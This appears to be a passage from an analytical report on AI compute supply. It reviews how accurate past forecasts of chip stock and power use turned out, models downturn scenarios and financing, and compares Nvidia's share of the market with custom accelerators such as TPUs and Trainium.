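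The result also depends on what Dean meant by "available". If the word refers to chips in use, the forecast was too high, because Epoch AI estimates those at 12 to 16 million H100e.

Dean projected 40 million H100e by the end of 2026. If additions grow 2.5-fold this year, cumulative sales will reach about 53 million, 1.3 times the forecast. Chips in operation would total about 42 million if installation takes one quarter and 33 million if it takes two, a range that includes Dean's figure. The 53 million is an extrapolation, however, and cumulative sales would be only 43 million, slightly above Dean's forecast, at the low end of the packaging and spending estimates.

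Forecasts for individual companies were much less accurate. The table adds Dean's projection of each company's 2025 purchases to its stock at the end of 2024 and compares the total with Epoch's later estimates.

| Company | Dean's forecast for end of 2025 (million H100e) | Epoch AI's later estimate (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | about 5 | 1.25 |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
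| xAI | 1.5 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4–0.5 |

xAI may simply be late with the purchases it had announced, since it now aims for about 1.4 million H100e at its Colossus 2 site. A forecast of the world total can absorb a miss like this if another buyer takes the chips, which is one reason to trust totals more than company plans.

Dean's power forecast was also less accurate than the capacity forecast. It put AI data centres at 15 GW in 2025 and 29 GW in 2026, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 need 20 to 30 GW of facility power, and those sold by the end of 2026 may need about 51 GW. Dean had the number of H100e roughly right but greatly underestimated how much electricity each one would need.

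### Electricity

Patel and colleagues read an early 2024 IEA report as forecasting that AI data centres would use 90 TWh in 2026, an average draw of about 10 GW. They treated this as equal to 10 GW of IT power. That is reasonable if, as in their worked example, equipment runs at 80 per cent of its rated load and cooling and other overheads add 25 per cent, because the two adjustments cancel.

They then divided by 1,389 watts, the power an H100 needs including its share of the server, storage and network, and got about 7.3 million H100s. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia alone to have shipped the equivalent of more than 5 million H100s by the end of 2024, and AI's power demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025.

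Later evidence supports them. Epoch's data imply a stock of about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, which tripled over the following year, so it passed 7.3 million in early 2025. The IEA's own recent figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 100 TWh in 2024 and 150 TWh in 2025. If their use grows by 25 to 50 per cent in 2026, it will reach 190 to 225 TWh, more than twice the 2024 forecast. Some of the difference arises because the recent figures cover whole sites, not only their AI servers.

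Patel and colleagues forecast that data centres would need 96 GW of IT power by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, with AI taking about 40 GW. They based this on estimates of accelerator shipments and a database of more than 3,500 data centres in North America. AI chips sold by the end of 2026 may need 36 to 51 GW of IT power. The low end assumes that the whole facility uses twice as much power as the chips, and the high end assumes that the IT equipment alone does, as in Patel and colleagues' figures for the H100. Their 40 GW forecast for AI is within this range. If they meant the middle of 2026, the outcome was closer to 23–32 GW, so their forecast was too high, but still much nearer than the IEA's.

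### Forecasts that were too high

The most extreme overestimate Patel and colleagues discuss comes from an older paper, *On Global Electricity Usage of Communications Technology*. In its worst case, data centres use 7,933 TWh in 2030, or 24 per cent of the world's electricity. The IEA puts actual use in 2025 at 485 TWh, so consumption would have to grow 16-fold in five years to reach that level. Estimates of this kind multiply expected internet traffic by the energy needed per unit of traffic, then allow for gains in efficiency. All three quantities are hard to predict, and a small error in the yearly efficiency gain compounds into a very large one over 15 years.

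Forecasters have made equally large errors by extrapolating from a surge. Early in 2024, Elon Musk said that AI computing capacity appeared to be growing tenfold every six months, and that there would not be enough electricity to run all the chips in 2025. At that pace, capacity would have grown from 1.8 million H100e in late 2023 to 180 million by the end of 2024, about 27 times the actual number.

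Patel and colleagues rejected Musk's rate, but extending the rate they measured would also have produced too high a forecast. They found that capacity had grown by 50 to 60 per cent a quarter since early 2023, which is a factor of 5 to 6.6 a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought capacity to between 46 and 77 million H100e by the end of 2025, when the actual total was about 20 million. They avoided this error by basing their forecast on the expected supply of packaging and memory.

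Chipmakers have also overestimated demand outside AI. In April 2024 TSMC cut its forecast for 2024 growth in the semiconductor market, excluding memory, to about 10 per cent. It also expected sales of car chips to fall, having predicted three months earlier that they would rise. TSMC was then underestimating its AI revenue, using the same planning system. This suggests that the direction of its errors depends on the state of each market rather than a fixed habit of caution.

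Projects have also run late, as Microsoft's Fairwater site has, although such delays usually move capacity into a later year and seldom remove it.

### The scorecard

Some outcomes for 2026 are provisional. The two AMD forecasts are values for 2025 on the path between AMD's starting and final figures.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Target year | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
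| AMD, 2023 (first estimate) | Accelerator sales | 2025 | $68bn | $200bn | 3.0 |
| AMD, December 2023 | Accelerator sales | 2025 | $130bn | $200bn | 1.5 |
| TSMC, January 2025 | Growth in AI revenue | 2025 | 2.0 times | 1.5–1.7 times | 0.8–0.9 |
| WSTS, December 2025 | All semiconductor sales | 2026 | $975bn | $1,510–1,555bn | 1.5–1.6 |
| Four hyperscalers, by April 2025 | Capex | 2025 | $320bn | $410bn | 1.3 |
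| Dean, April 2025 | H100e at end of year | 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold | 1.1 |
| Dean, April 2025 | H100e at end of year | 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold | 1.3 |
| DIGITIMES, mid-2025 | TSMC packaging, wafers a month | 2026 | 88,000 | 115,000–140,000 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Dean, April 2025 | AI facility power | 2025 | 15 GW | 20–30 GW | 1.3–2.0 |
| IEA, early 2024 | AI electricity use | 2026 | 90 TWh | 190–225 TWh | 2.1–2.5 |
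| Patel and colleagues, March 2024 | AI IT power | 2026 | 40 GW | 36–51 GW | 0.9–1.3 |

Most of the forecasts in the table were too low, but the table is not a random sample. A company that raises its estimate tends to repeat the old one to show how fast its market is growing, as Su did in 2023 and 2026, while a company that misses its target has no similar reason to remind investors of it.

### Why the forecasts missed

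Much of the error came from a wrong starting figure. AMD's first estimate was a third too low for the year it was made. Forecasters are often unsure of current figures as well as future ones, and compounding carries the initial error through to the final year.

Forecasters also tend to expect growth to slow as soon as the current year ends. TSMC predicted in 2024 that its AI revenue would more than double that year but grow by an average of only 50 per cent a year over five years. McKinsey forecast in 2025 that companies would add 31 GW of AI capacity in 2030, about as much as the chips sold this year may need. These forecasters were right that growth would slow, but it slowed more gradually than they expected.

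This is partly because suppliers respond to demand. In April 2024 TSMC planned to start volume production at its second Arizona factory in 2028, and it now expects to start in the third quarter of 2027. It has also converted 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers. A forecast that treats announced capacity as fixed misses such changes, which is also why DIGITIMES's packaging figure is now too low.

Suppliers have good reason to announce cautious plans. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that he believed each customer's demand figures, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several customers may each plan to win the same business, so forecasts that add up their requests overstate what they will buy. TSMC discounts the total and checks the progress of data centres to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage, because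 an empty factory costs it far more than a postponed order. Forecasts based on TSMC's plans are therefore cautious too.

Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, however. AMD benefits when investors believe its market is large, and its early estimates were still too low.

### What past errors imply for 2030

Multiplying today's forecasts by the average past ratio would be unreliable because the underestimates are not independent. AMD, TSMC, the hyperscalers and the IEA all failed to foresee the same boom, so a dozen misses may provide little more evidence than one or two. The boom could also end while forecasters are still raising their estimates. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he told analysts in July that he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

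Forecasters have also had time to correct themselves. A forecast made today starts from a market of $200 billion, not $30 billion, so it already includes most of the surge that earlier forecasts missed. The recent forecasts with the lowest ratios, such as Dean's for 2025, were made after the surge. Growth rates that were too low for a small industry also may not be too low for a large one. Continued rapid growth now depends on raising trillions of dollars and displacing most other users of advanced chip factories, which it did not in 2023.

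The size of past errors is more useful than their direction for judging projections to 2030. Dean expected additions to grow 2.2-fold in 2025 and they grew 2.7-fold, an error of a little over 20 per cent. TSMC's forecast for its AI revenue that year was too high by a similar proportion. Europe 2031's path to 300 GW of AI facility power at the end of 2030 requires additions to grow by about 30 per cent a year after 2026, a factor of 1.3. If the actual factor is 20 per cent higher, at 1.56, the total reaches about 475 GW. If the forecast factor is 20 per cent too high, the actual factor is 1.08 and the total is about 200 GW.

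That range includes both Gartner's 210 GW and the AI Futures Project's older figure of 435 GW, so either could prove right if errors no larger than those of 2025 were repeated for four years. The top of the range would be harder to reach than the bottom. Companies would have to add about 180 GW in 2030, which would take roughly 70 per cent of the world's EUV capacity on Patel's figures, whereas reaching the bottom would only require additions to keep growing by about 8 per cent a year.

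## What would an investment downturn or weak demand do to the total?

A fall in spending would slow the growth of the installed stock long before the stock began to shrink. The identity that links stock and additions shows why:

stock at the end of next year = stock at the end of this year − retirements + (spending × computing capacity per dollar)

Spending affects only how much capacity is added each year. If buyers halved their budgets in 2027, they would still be adding chips, and the total would fall only if owners retired more capacity than they added. Few chips are old enough to retire, because companies bought most of them in the past two years. Each dollar also usually buys about 30 per cent more computing capacity than the year before, so even a flat budget would add more each year. Epoch AI notes that flat spending could keep the total growing for years.

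### An illustrative calculation

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. Every row starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, adds 33 million in 2026 and assumes that no chips retire. The first row fixes the growth of additions directly. In the other rows, value for money improves by 30 per cent a year. The power column starts from the 51 GW that chips sold by the end of 2026 may need, and assumes that computing per watt improves by 27 per cent a year.

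| Spending from 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) | Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) | Facility power at end of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for additions to grow 2.5-fold a year | 136 | 2,150 | 930 |
| Grows by 23% a year | 106 | 540 | 280 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 96 | 320 | 180 |
| Halves for two years, then returns to the 2026 level | 74 | 270 | 150 |
| Halves and stays there | 74 | 185 | 120 |

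If spending halves, buyers add about 21 million H100e in 2027 instead of the 43 million a flat budget would buy. The stock still grows by 40 per cent that year, and by 2030 it is three and a half times its size at the end of 2026. The power needed in that case is close to the 110 GW implied by the IEA's central forecast.

The 30 per cent improvement matters as much as the budget. Without it, flat spending would also lead to about 185 million H100e, and halved spending would lead to about 120 million. This year's memory prices may already have cancelled the usual improvement.

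But a downturn would probably make chips cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, before the latest rise in memory prices, and sells for $30,000 or more. Nvidia could cut that price by a third and still charge more than three times the cost of production. Epoch estimated that the average H100 price fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, even though demand was strong. Memory would probably get cheaper too if AI companies stopped bidding for it. Halving spending would therefore probably reduce additions by less than half.

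### How long do the chips last?

Retirements affect the total much more when additions stop growing than in a boom. The next table repeats three of the cases with fixed working lives, covering Epoch's range of three to six years.

| Working life | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year (million H100e in 2030) | Flat spending | Halved spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retirements | 2,150 | 320 | 185 |
| 6 years | 2,140 | 310 | 180 |
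| 5 years | 2,130 | 300 | 165 |
| 4 years | 2,090 | 265 | 135 |
| 3 years | 2,010 | 220 | 110 |

If chips last four years, retirements remove more than a quarter of the total in the halved case, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the boom. Most of the loss comes late, because the 33 million H100e bought in 2026 all retire in 2030. The stock grows by only 14 million that year. If chips last three years, the 2026 purchases retire in 2029 and growth almost stops. With a four-year life, the stock would shrink in 2030 only if spending were about two-thirds below its 2026 level.

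Owners would probably keep their chips longer in a slump than these fixed lifespans suggest. Electricity for an H100 costs between 8 and 31 cents an hour, while the chip rents for $2 or more by Patel's figures. Rents could fall by 80 per cent and still cover the electricity, though not the debt on the chip. A company that cannot afford replacements has good reason to keep old chips running, and one with spare power does not need to scrap them to make room for new ones. The five- and six-year rows are therefore better guides to a downturn than the three-year row.

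### Can the largest buyers keep paying?

The main reason to expect a downturn is that spending has grown faster than the cash that pays for it. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown by about 23 per cent a year since the second quarter of 2023, while their cash payments for property and equipment had grown by about 70 per cent a year. If those trends continued, the payments would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on the period used to fit the cash-flow trend.

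Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow and Amazon's was about to, while Epoch's trends put the crossover in early 2027 for Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and 2028 for Microsoft. Amazon's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). In October the same outlet reported that free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta had turned negative, sooner than Epoch's trends implied.

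These companies are now raising outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) also reports large leases. All five remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its life, so a surge in spending reduces profits only gradually.

Running out of free cash flow would not force the five to cut spending. If they stopped borrowing and spent all their operating cash on capex, their capex could still grow by 23 per cent a year. If the whole industry's spending grew at that rate, the stock would reach 540 million H100e in 2030 and need about 280 GW, close to Europe 2031's forecast of 300 GW. An end to borrowing would therefore rule out 2.5-fold growth but not the slower supply-based projections.

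That calculation is generous because it leaves nothing for dividends or acquisitions. It also assumes everyone else has the finances of five rich companies. Those five owned 71 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but many of the other owners depend much more on lenders.

### Is there enough revenue?

Weak demand would lower the total more than scarce credit would, because it would also reduce the cash coming in. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) found that revenue at the four largest spenders grew by an average of 16.5 per cent in 2025, while their capex grew by 60 per cent. Their plans at the time implied a wider gap in 2026, with revenue growing by 15.5 per cent and capex by 80 per cent.

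Dubach (2026), in *AI Capex Arms Race*, cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure. Dubach puts the industry's actual AI revenue at roughly $50–100 billion. The $600 billion figure is plausible. If each gigawatt has to earn the $10–13 billion a year that Patel and the interviewer used, the 51 GW needed by chips sold through 2026 must earn $510–660 billion a year.

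However, the smaller figure understates what the hardware earns. Meta and Google use many of their accelerators to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and the return appears as advertising revenue. Epoch estimates that the five leading AI developers used less than half of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. Comparing sales of AI products with the cost of all AI hardware therefore exaggerates the shortfall, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

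AI developers' revenue has grown very quickly. Anthropic's rose from an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. This suggests that use has so far grown faster than efficiency, though Dubach warns that rapidly falling costs per answer could leave existing GPUs stranded.

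Current shortages are weaker evidence about demand in 2028 than about demand in the near term. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. In April Anthropic had too little capacity and was limiting paying users, but the same uncertainty could leave a developer with too much. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about twice its annualized revenue in February, so OpenAI depends on continued growth or on investors to cover the difference.

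Investors' confidence has been uneven this year, and not only in specialist cloud companies. Nvidia's shares fell by 8 per cent in a month despite strong results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Such swings are poor predictors of demand, but they affect how much money companies can raise by selling shares.

A slump in AI spending could also weaken the wider economy. According to Epoch AI, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Halving that investment would remove spending equal to 0.7 per cent of GDP, although foreign chipmakers would bear part of that loss.

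### Who will lend to AI developers?

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for a $50 billion expansion announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch found almost $50 billion of debt connected with the project, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the leading developers.

The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and the equipment is the collateral. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use.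 Google provides partial guarantees.

The interest rates show how lenders judge the risk. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but asked for 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that it does not. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap, because the lenders of the $4.5 billion are also repaid last. Still, some investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's future revenue without a guarantee, and they did so before most of this year's growth in that revenue.

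It is much less certain that this arrangement can grow to the size the forecasts require. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost almost $700 billion. If Broadcom supported the same share of the debt, its guarantees would total about $600 billion, although its exposure to each deal would shrink as the developer paid. Broadcom and Google also earn money from TPUs, so a slump in demand would weaken the guarantors just when lenders needed their guarantees.

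Unlike Epoch, The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, in its account of a panel with executives from the specialist cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views may be right about different borrowers. Anthropic had two large suppliers to vouch for its project, while a smaller cloud company without such support has to pay more or build less.

### Published low cases

The main institutional scenarios for weak growth date from 2025, and this year's purchases have made them much less likely. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* includes a Headwinds Case, in which people adopt AI more slowly than expected, while local bottlenecks and tight supply chains delay construction. In this scenario, electricity use at all data centres levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030, compared with 945 TWh in 2030 in the IEA's 2025 Base Case.

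Data centres that do not focus on AI used about 335 TWh in 2025, and the Base Case projects about 485 TWh for them in 2030. If their 2030 use falls between those figures, a total of 700 TWh leaves 215 to 365 TWh for AI. At the IEA's capacity factor of 48 per cent, that is about 51 to 87 GW of facility power. Chips sold by the end of this year may need 51 GW, so the stock could grow by at most 9 GW a year until 2030. The worked example adds about 16 GW a year even with spending halved.

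Computing capacity could keep growing even if electricity use plateaued, as the IEA notes. If owners replaced every chip in a 51 GW fleet with chips as efficient as the example assumes for 2030, the fleet's capacity would grow from 53 million to about 140 million H100e with the same power.

It is unclear whether the IEA still considers Headwinds plausible. The lowest figure for 2035 in its 2026 update is 942 TWh, well above the 700 TWh in Headwinds. But *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a reviewer of the 2025 report, describes a cut to the near-term Lift-Off Case as the only significant revision, so the agency may have left Headwinds out of the update instead of raising it.

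McKinsey's "constrained demand" scenario adds 78 GW for AI between 2025 and 2030. The scenario also reflects supply shortages, technological disruption and geopolitical uncertainty. Chips sold in 2025 and 2026 may need 44 to 50 GW of the 78, which leaves 7 to 9 GW a year from 2027 through 2030, less than a third of this year's additions. If McKinsey counts only IT power, the scenario allows for larger additions, but they would still have to fall by about half or more from this year's level.

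### The delayed effects

Capacity would keep arriving for some time after new orders stopped. Anthropic's lenders, for example, will release their money in about 16 stages as the TPUs arrive, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. Companies would also finish many of the buildings they had started.

If a buyer failed, another company would probably take over its chips. Under the TPU deal, Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. AI companies already rent capacity to rivals while demand is strong. xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed this year to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. In a slump, fewer companies would want the chips, and some would sit idle. Epoch AI's count of delivered chips would still include them, so electricity consumption could fall while the measured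 stock kept rising.

The effect on factories would take longest to appear. New memory plants due in late 2027 and 2028 would open in a weak market and lower prices for anyone still buying. But a chip factory takes two to three years to build, so if TSMC cancelled one in 2027, its output would be missing in 2029 or 2030.

Existing factories could support a return to the 2026 level of spending, as in the two-year slump in the first table, but not a rapid catch-up. After two years of halved spending, the stock would need about 83 GW of power at the end of 2028. To reach 300 GW by the end of 2030, an industry that had just stopped expanding would then have to add about 108 GW a year, three and a half times this year's additions. Even a short slump could therefore put the higher forecasts for 2030 out of reach.

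## How will the total divide between Nvidia GPUs and custom chips?

Nvidia designed over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity that existed at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Data that Epoch released in January put the share at "over 60 per cent". Both figures refer to roughly the same date, so the increase is a revision, not a gain that Nvidia made during 2026.

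Most of the rest is custom accelerators. Google's TPU is the most common, followed by Amazon's Trainium. Microsoft, with Maia, and Meta, with MTIA, make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, and Epoch AI leaves their chips out of its count. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, developed with Broadcom, began shipping in mid-2026.

Google's supply is growing fastest. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the increase partly to faster chips, since the number of TPUs rose by only 65 per cent, to about 800,000.

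Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of its share at that time. Epoch's quarter is probably Broadcom's financial quarter, which ended on 2 August, a week after one of Nvidia's. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for its own quarter. Suppose that 80 per cent of this came from computing products and the rest from networking, and that every chip was a B300 sold at $43,000, the middle of Epoch's price range:

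$71 billion ÷ $43,000 = 1.65 million chips, or 4.1 million H100e

If all other suppliers together added 1 million H100e, Nvidia's share of the quarter's additions was about 58 per cent. That share may be a low point, because Nvidia was between chip generations. Its new Rubin chips brought in their first $20 billion the following quarter (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

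### Four ways to measure a share

Forecasters measure market share in chips, dollars, power or computing capacity, and the resulting shares can differ several-fold. The table compares the Trainium2 chips that Amazon deployed in 2025 with the Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October of that year. The Trainium2 figures are estimates from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

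| Measure | Trainium2 | Nvidia Blackwell | Trainium2's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | 44% |
| Chip power | 1.0 GW | 3.2 GW | 24% |
| Computing capacity (8-bit) | 1.3 million H100e | 6.4 million H100e | 17% |
| Purchase cost | $8bn | $100bn | 7% |

Trainium2's share is lowest in dollars because Amazon pays its suppliers only about $4,000 per chip, while Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of about 75 per cent. When a large buyer replaces GPUs with its own chips, Nvidia therefore loses much more revenue than the custom-chip suppliers gain. Custom chips could also outnumber GPUs while Nvidia still supplies most of the computing capacity.

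### Why large buyers want their own chips

The main attraction of custom chips is their price. A Trainium2 costs $4,000 and has two-thirds of an H100's speed, so it costs about $6,000 per H100e, compared with about $17,000 for a B300. TPUs cost about the same as Trainium2. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that custom accelerators made up 73 per cent of Broadcom's $16.7 billion of AI revenue in the summer quarter. Dividing that $12.2 billion by 2 million H100e gives $6,100 per H100e, and the true figure for TPUs is slightly lower because some of the revenue came from other customers' chips.

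The saving on a complete system is smaller, because TPUs also need servers, networking and buildings. The chip analyst Peddie estimates that the full cost of owning TPUs is 44 per cent below that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 server. Designing a chip is expensive no matter how few are made, so it saves money only for companies that need very large numbers of them.

Google is trying to cut costs further by having MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, rather than Broadcom work on some TPUs. Broadcom buys the HBM for the chips it supplies and marks it up by 15 to 20 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments*. Google can avoid that markup by buying the memory itself.

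A custom chip can also suit its owner's work better than a GPU. Meta designed MTIA for inference and for choosing what to show its users. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that Jalapeno, which is built around OpenAI's models, runs leading AI models at half the cost of a GPU and outperforms Nvidia's Blackwell chips at inference. Tan has an interest in making the chip look good, and it may do less well on other companies' models.

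Buyers can gain from an alternative to Nvidia without installing it, because they can use it to negotiate. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs' cost advantage is large enough for customers to benefit before they turn one on. Such bargaining has not yet much reduced Nvidia's overall profitability. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

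### What favours Nvidia, and where AMD fits

Programmers have written AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for almost two decades. The largest developers can afford to adapt their models to other chips, as Anthropic has done for TPUs and Trainium, but many smaller customers cannot.

Nvidia also sells to almost everyone, including companies that make their own accelerators. Patel said in March that Google had to install large numbers of GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. Having many customers makes it less risky for Nvidia to order chips early, because if one customer turns chips down, another will probably buy them. OpenAI, by contrast, could not easily resell surplus Jalapenos. Google is reducing its own risk by selling TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic.

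Like Nvidia, AMD sells GPUs to all buyers, but on a much smaller scale. You et al. estimate that its AI GPU revenue was $3.8–5.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, or 3 to 5 per cent of what Nvidia earned from AI computing products over a similar period. AMD's new Helios system, which holds 72 GPUs, could raise its share. Futurum Group counts commitments of up to 6 GW each from OpenAI and Meta and up to 2 GW from Anthropic. Oracle also planned to start with 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

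Even if customers take all 14 GW of AMD's chips by 2030, that would be only about 6 per cent of the capacity added after 2026 on Europe 2031's path to 300 GW. AMD would need many more orders to significantly change the split between Nvidia and custom chips.

### Supply contracts may settle the split first

When factories are full, chip designers' shares depend more on who reserved capacity than on which chips buyers prefer. Patel attributes Nvidia's expected 70 per cent share of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027 to non-cancellable orders it placed well before Google and Amazon did. Delays to some of Google's and Amazon's chips had also made the two companies' needs look less certain.

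According to Patel, Google ordered too late to get all the TPU capacity it wanted. It asked TSMC for more several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. When it later wanted still more, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data, so his account of the companies' reasoning is partly guesswork.

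The timing of the jump in TPU shipments in mid-2026 supports Patel's argument, although the jump itself seems to contradict the claim that Google was short of supply. In August 2025, about a year before Broadcom delivered the chips, SemiAnalysis had noticed large upward revisions to Google's 2026 orders. Nvidia's data-centre revenue also more than doubled over that year, despite the extra TPUs.

Patel's figure of 70 per cent for Nvidia's share of 3 nm production is harder to reconcile with forecasts for 2027. At the interviewer's round figure of 150,000 wafers a month and Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that share would support about 23 GW of Nvidia systems a year and leave about 10 GW for everyone else. But DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that Google alone will ship 8 million TPUs that year. These would need at least 8 GW, based on Anthropic's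 order of 1 million TPUs for slightly more than 1 GW, or 15 GW, based on twice the TPUv7's rated power. Amazon, AMD and others would also need wafers from the remaining 30 per cent.

Either TSMC will make more than 150,000 of these wafers a month, TPUs need fewer wafers per gigawatt than Rubin systems, or Nvidia will get less than 70 per cent. TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, so extra production probably explains at least part of the difference.

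Suppliers are now making commitments for 2028. Tan said Broadcom had secured enough supply for AI revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Nvidia's commitments had reached $390 billion by November. Patel cited $90 billion of long-term contracts in March, but the two figures may not cover the same things.

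Reserving wafers does not guarantee finished accelerators. DIGITIMES expects shortages of circuit boards and special glass cloth as well as HBM and substrates. It also reports that Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with less memory. Broadcom keeps its forecast down because customers may not have data centres ready, though its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that it could ship "significantly more".

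### What chipmakers and analysts project

Most projections for 2027 and 2028 are in numbers of chips, while most for 2030 are in dollars. The table includes a forecast by the brokerage Fubon, which TechSpot described as a rumour, and two older forecasts, one from Bajarin's *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* (2025) and one from TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026).

| Forecaster | Year | Unit | Projection |
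|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | 2027 | Chips | Nvidia 9.1 million (35%); Google 8.0 million (31%); all custom chips 15.3 million (59%) |
| Peddie | 2028 | Chips | Google 7 million |
| Fubon | 2028 | Chips | Nvidia 12.4 million; Google 12–15 million |
| Counterpoint Research | 2028 | Chips | TPUs from MediaTek nearly 5 million |
| Broadcom | 2028 (financial year) | Revenue | $230bn for its AI chips, including networking |
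| Bajarin | 2030 | Revenue | Nvidia over $600bn; Broadcom's AI business $90–120bn |
| TechInsights | 2030 | Revenue | Over $800bn for all AI processors and accelerators |
| AMD | 2030 | Revenue | $1.4tn for all AI accelerators |

DIGITIMES expects custom chips to outnumber GPUs for the first time in 2027, but Nvidia would still supply a larger share of the computing capacity than of the chips. Its 35 per cent of the chips would provide 48 per cent of the capacity if half of them were Blackwells at 2.5 H100e, half were Rubins at the six H100e Dean expected, and all other chips averaged 2.5 H100e, as this summer's TPUs did. But Tan says the newest TPU performs at least as well as Rubin. If Google's chips matched Nvidia's average speed, Nvidia's share of capacity would fall to 41 per cent.

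Fubon's forecast for 2028 would require a very large share of TSMC's output. The ninth-generation TPU will have four processor dies, so 12 to 15 million TPUs would need 48 to 60 million dies. If each die is close to the largest printable size and a third fail, Google would use 100,000 to 125,000 wafers a month. That is not far below all 3 nm production in March, which was about 150,000 wafers. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, suggests that Google might turn to Intel's factories. Smaller dies would reduce the number of wafers needed, but Fubon's figure still looks more like an ambition than production capacity Google has already secured.

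Forecasts of TPU production have risen quickly. DIGITIMES now expects 8 million TPUs in 2027, more than the 7 million that Peddie forecast for 2028.

The dollar forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. Bajarin expected Nvidia to earn more than $600 billion a year by 2030. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the current quarter, or $520 billion at an annual rate. Broadcom expects to reach the upper part of Bajarin's 2030 range in its 2027 financial year.

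AMD's $1.4 trillion figure may also be too low, at least for the next few years. If the accelerator market grew to that size at a constant rate from $200 billion in 2025, it would reach about $640 billion in 2028. Custom chips would account for $168 billion of that if they stay at 73 per cent of Broadcom's AI revenue, leaving about $475 billion for Nvidia and everyone else. Nvidia's computing products bring in about $345 billion a year at the October quarter's rate, so that revenue could grow by less than 40 per cent in total over about two years.

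Broadcom's Tan expects the company to ship $350 billion of AI chips in the next two financial years to customers who plan about 30 GW of capacity, though they may not switch all of it on by then. Anthropic has the largest share and is due to receive 5 GW of TPUs in 2027, and it might take another 10 GW in 2028. As recently as April, City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* put Anthropic's order at about 3.5 GW from 2027.

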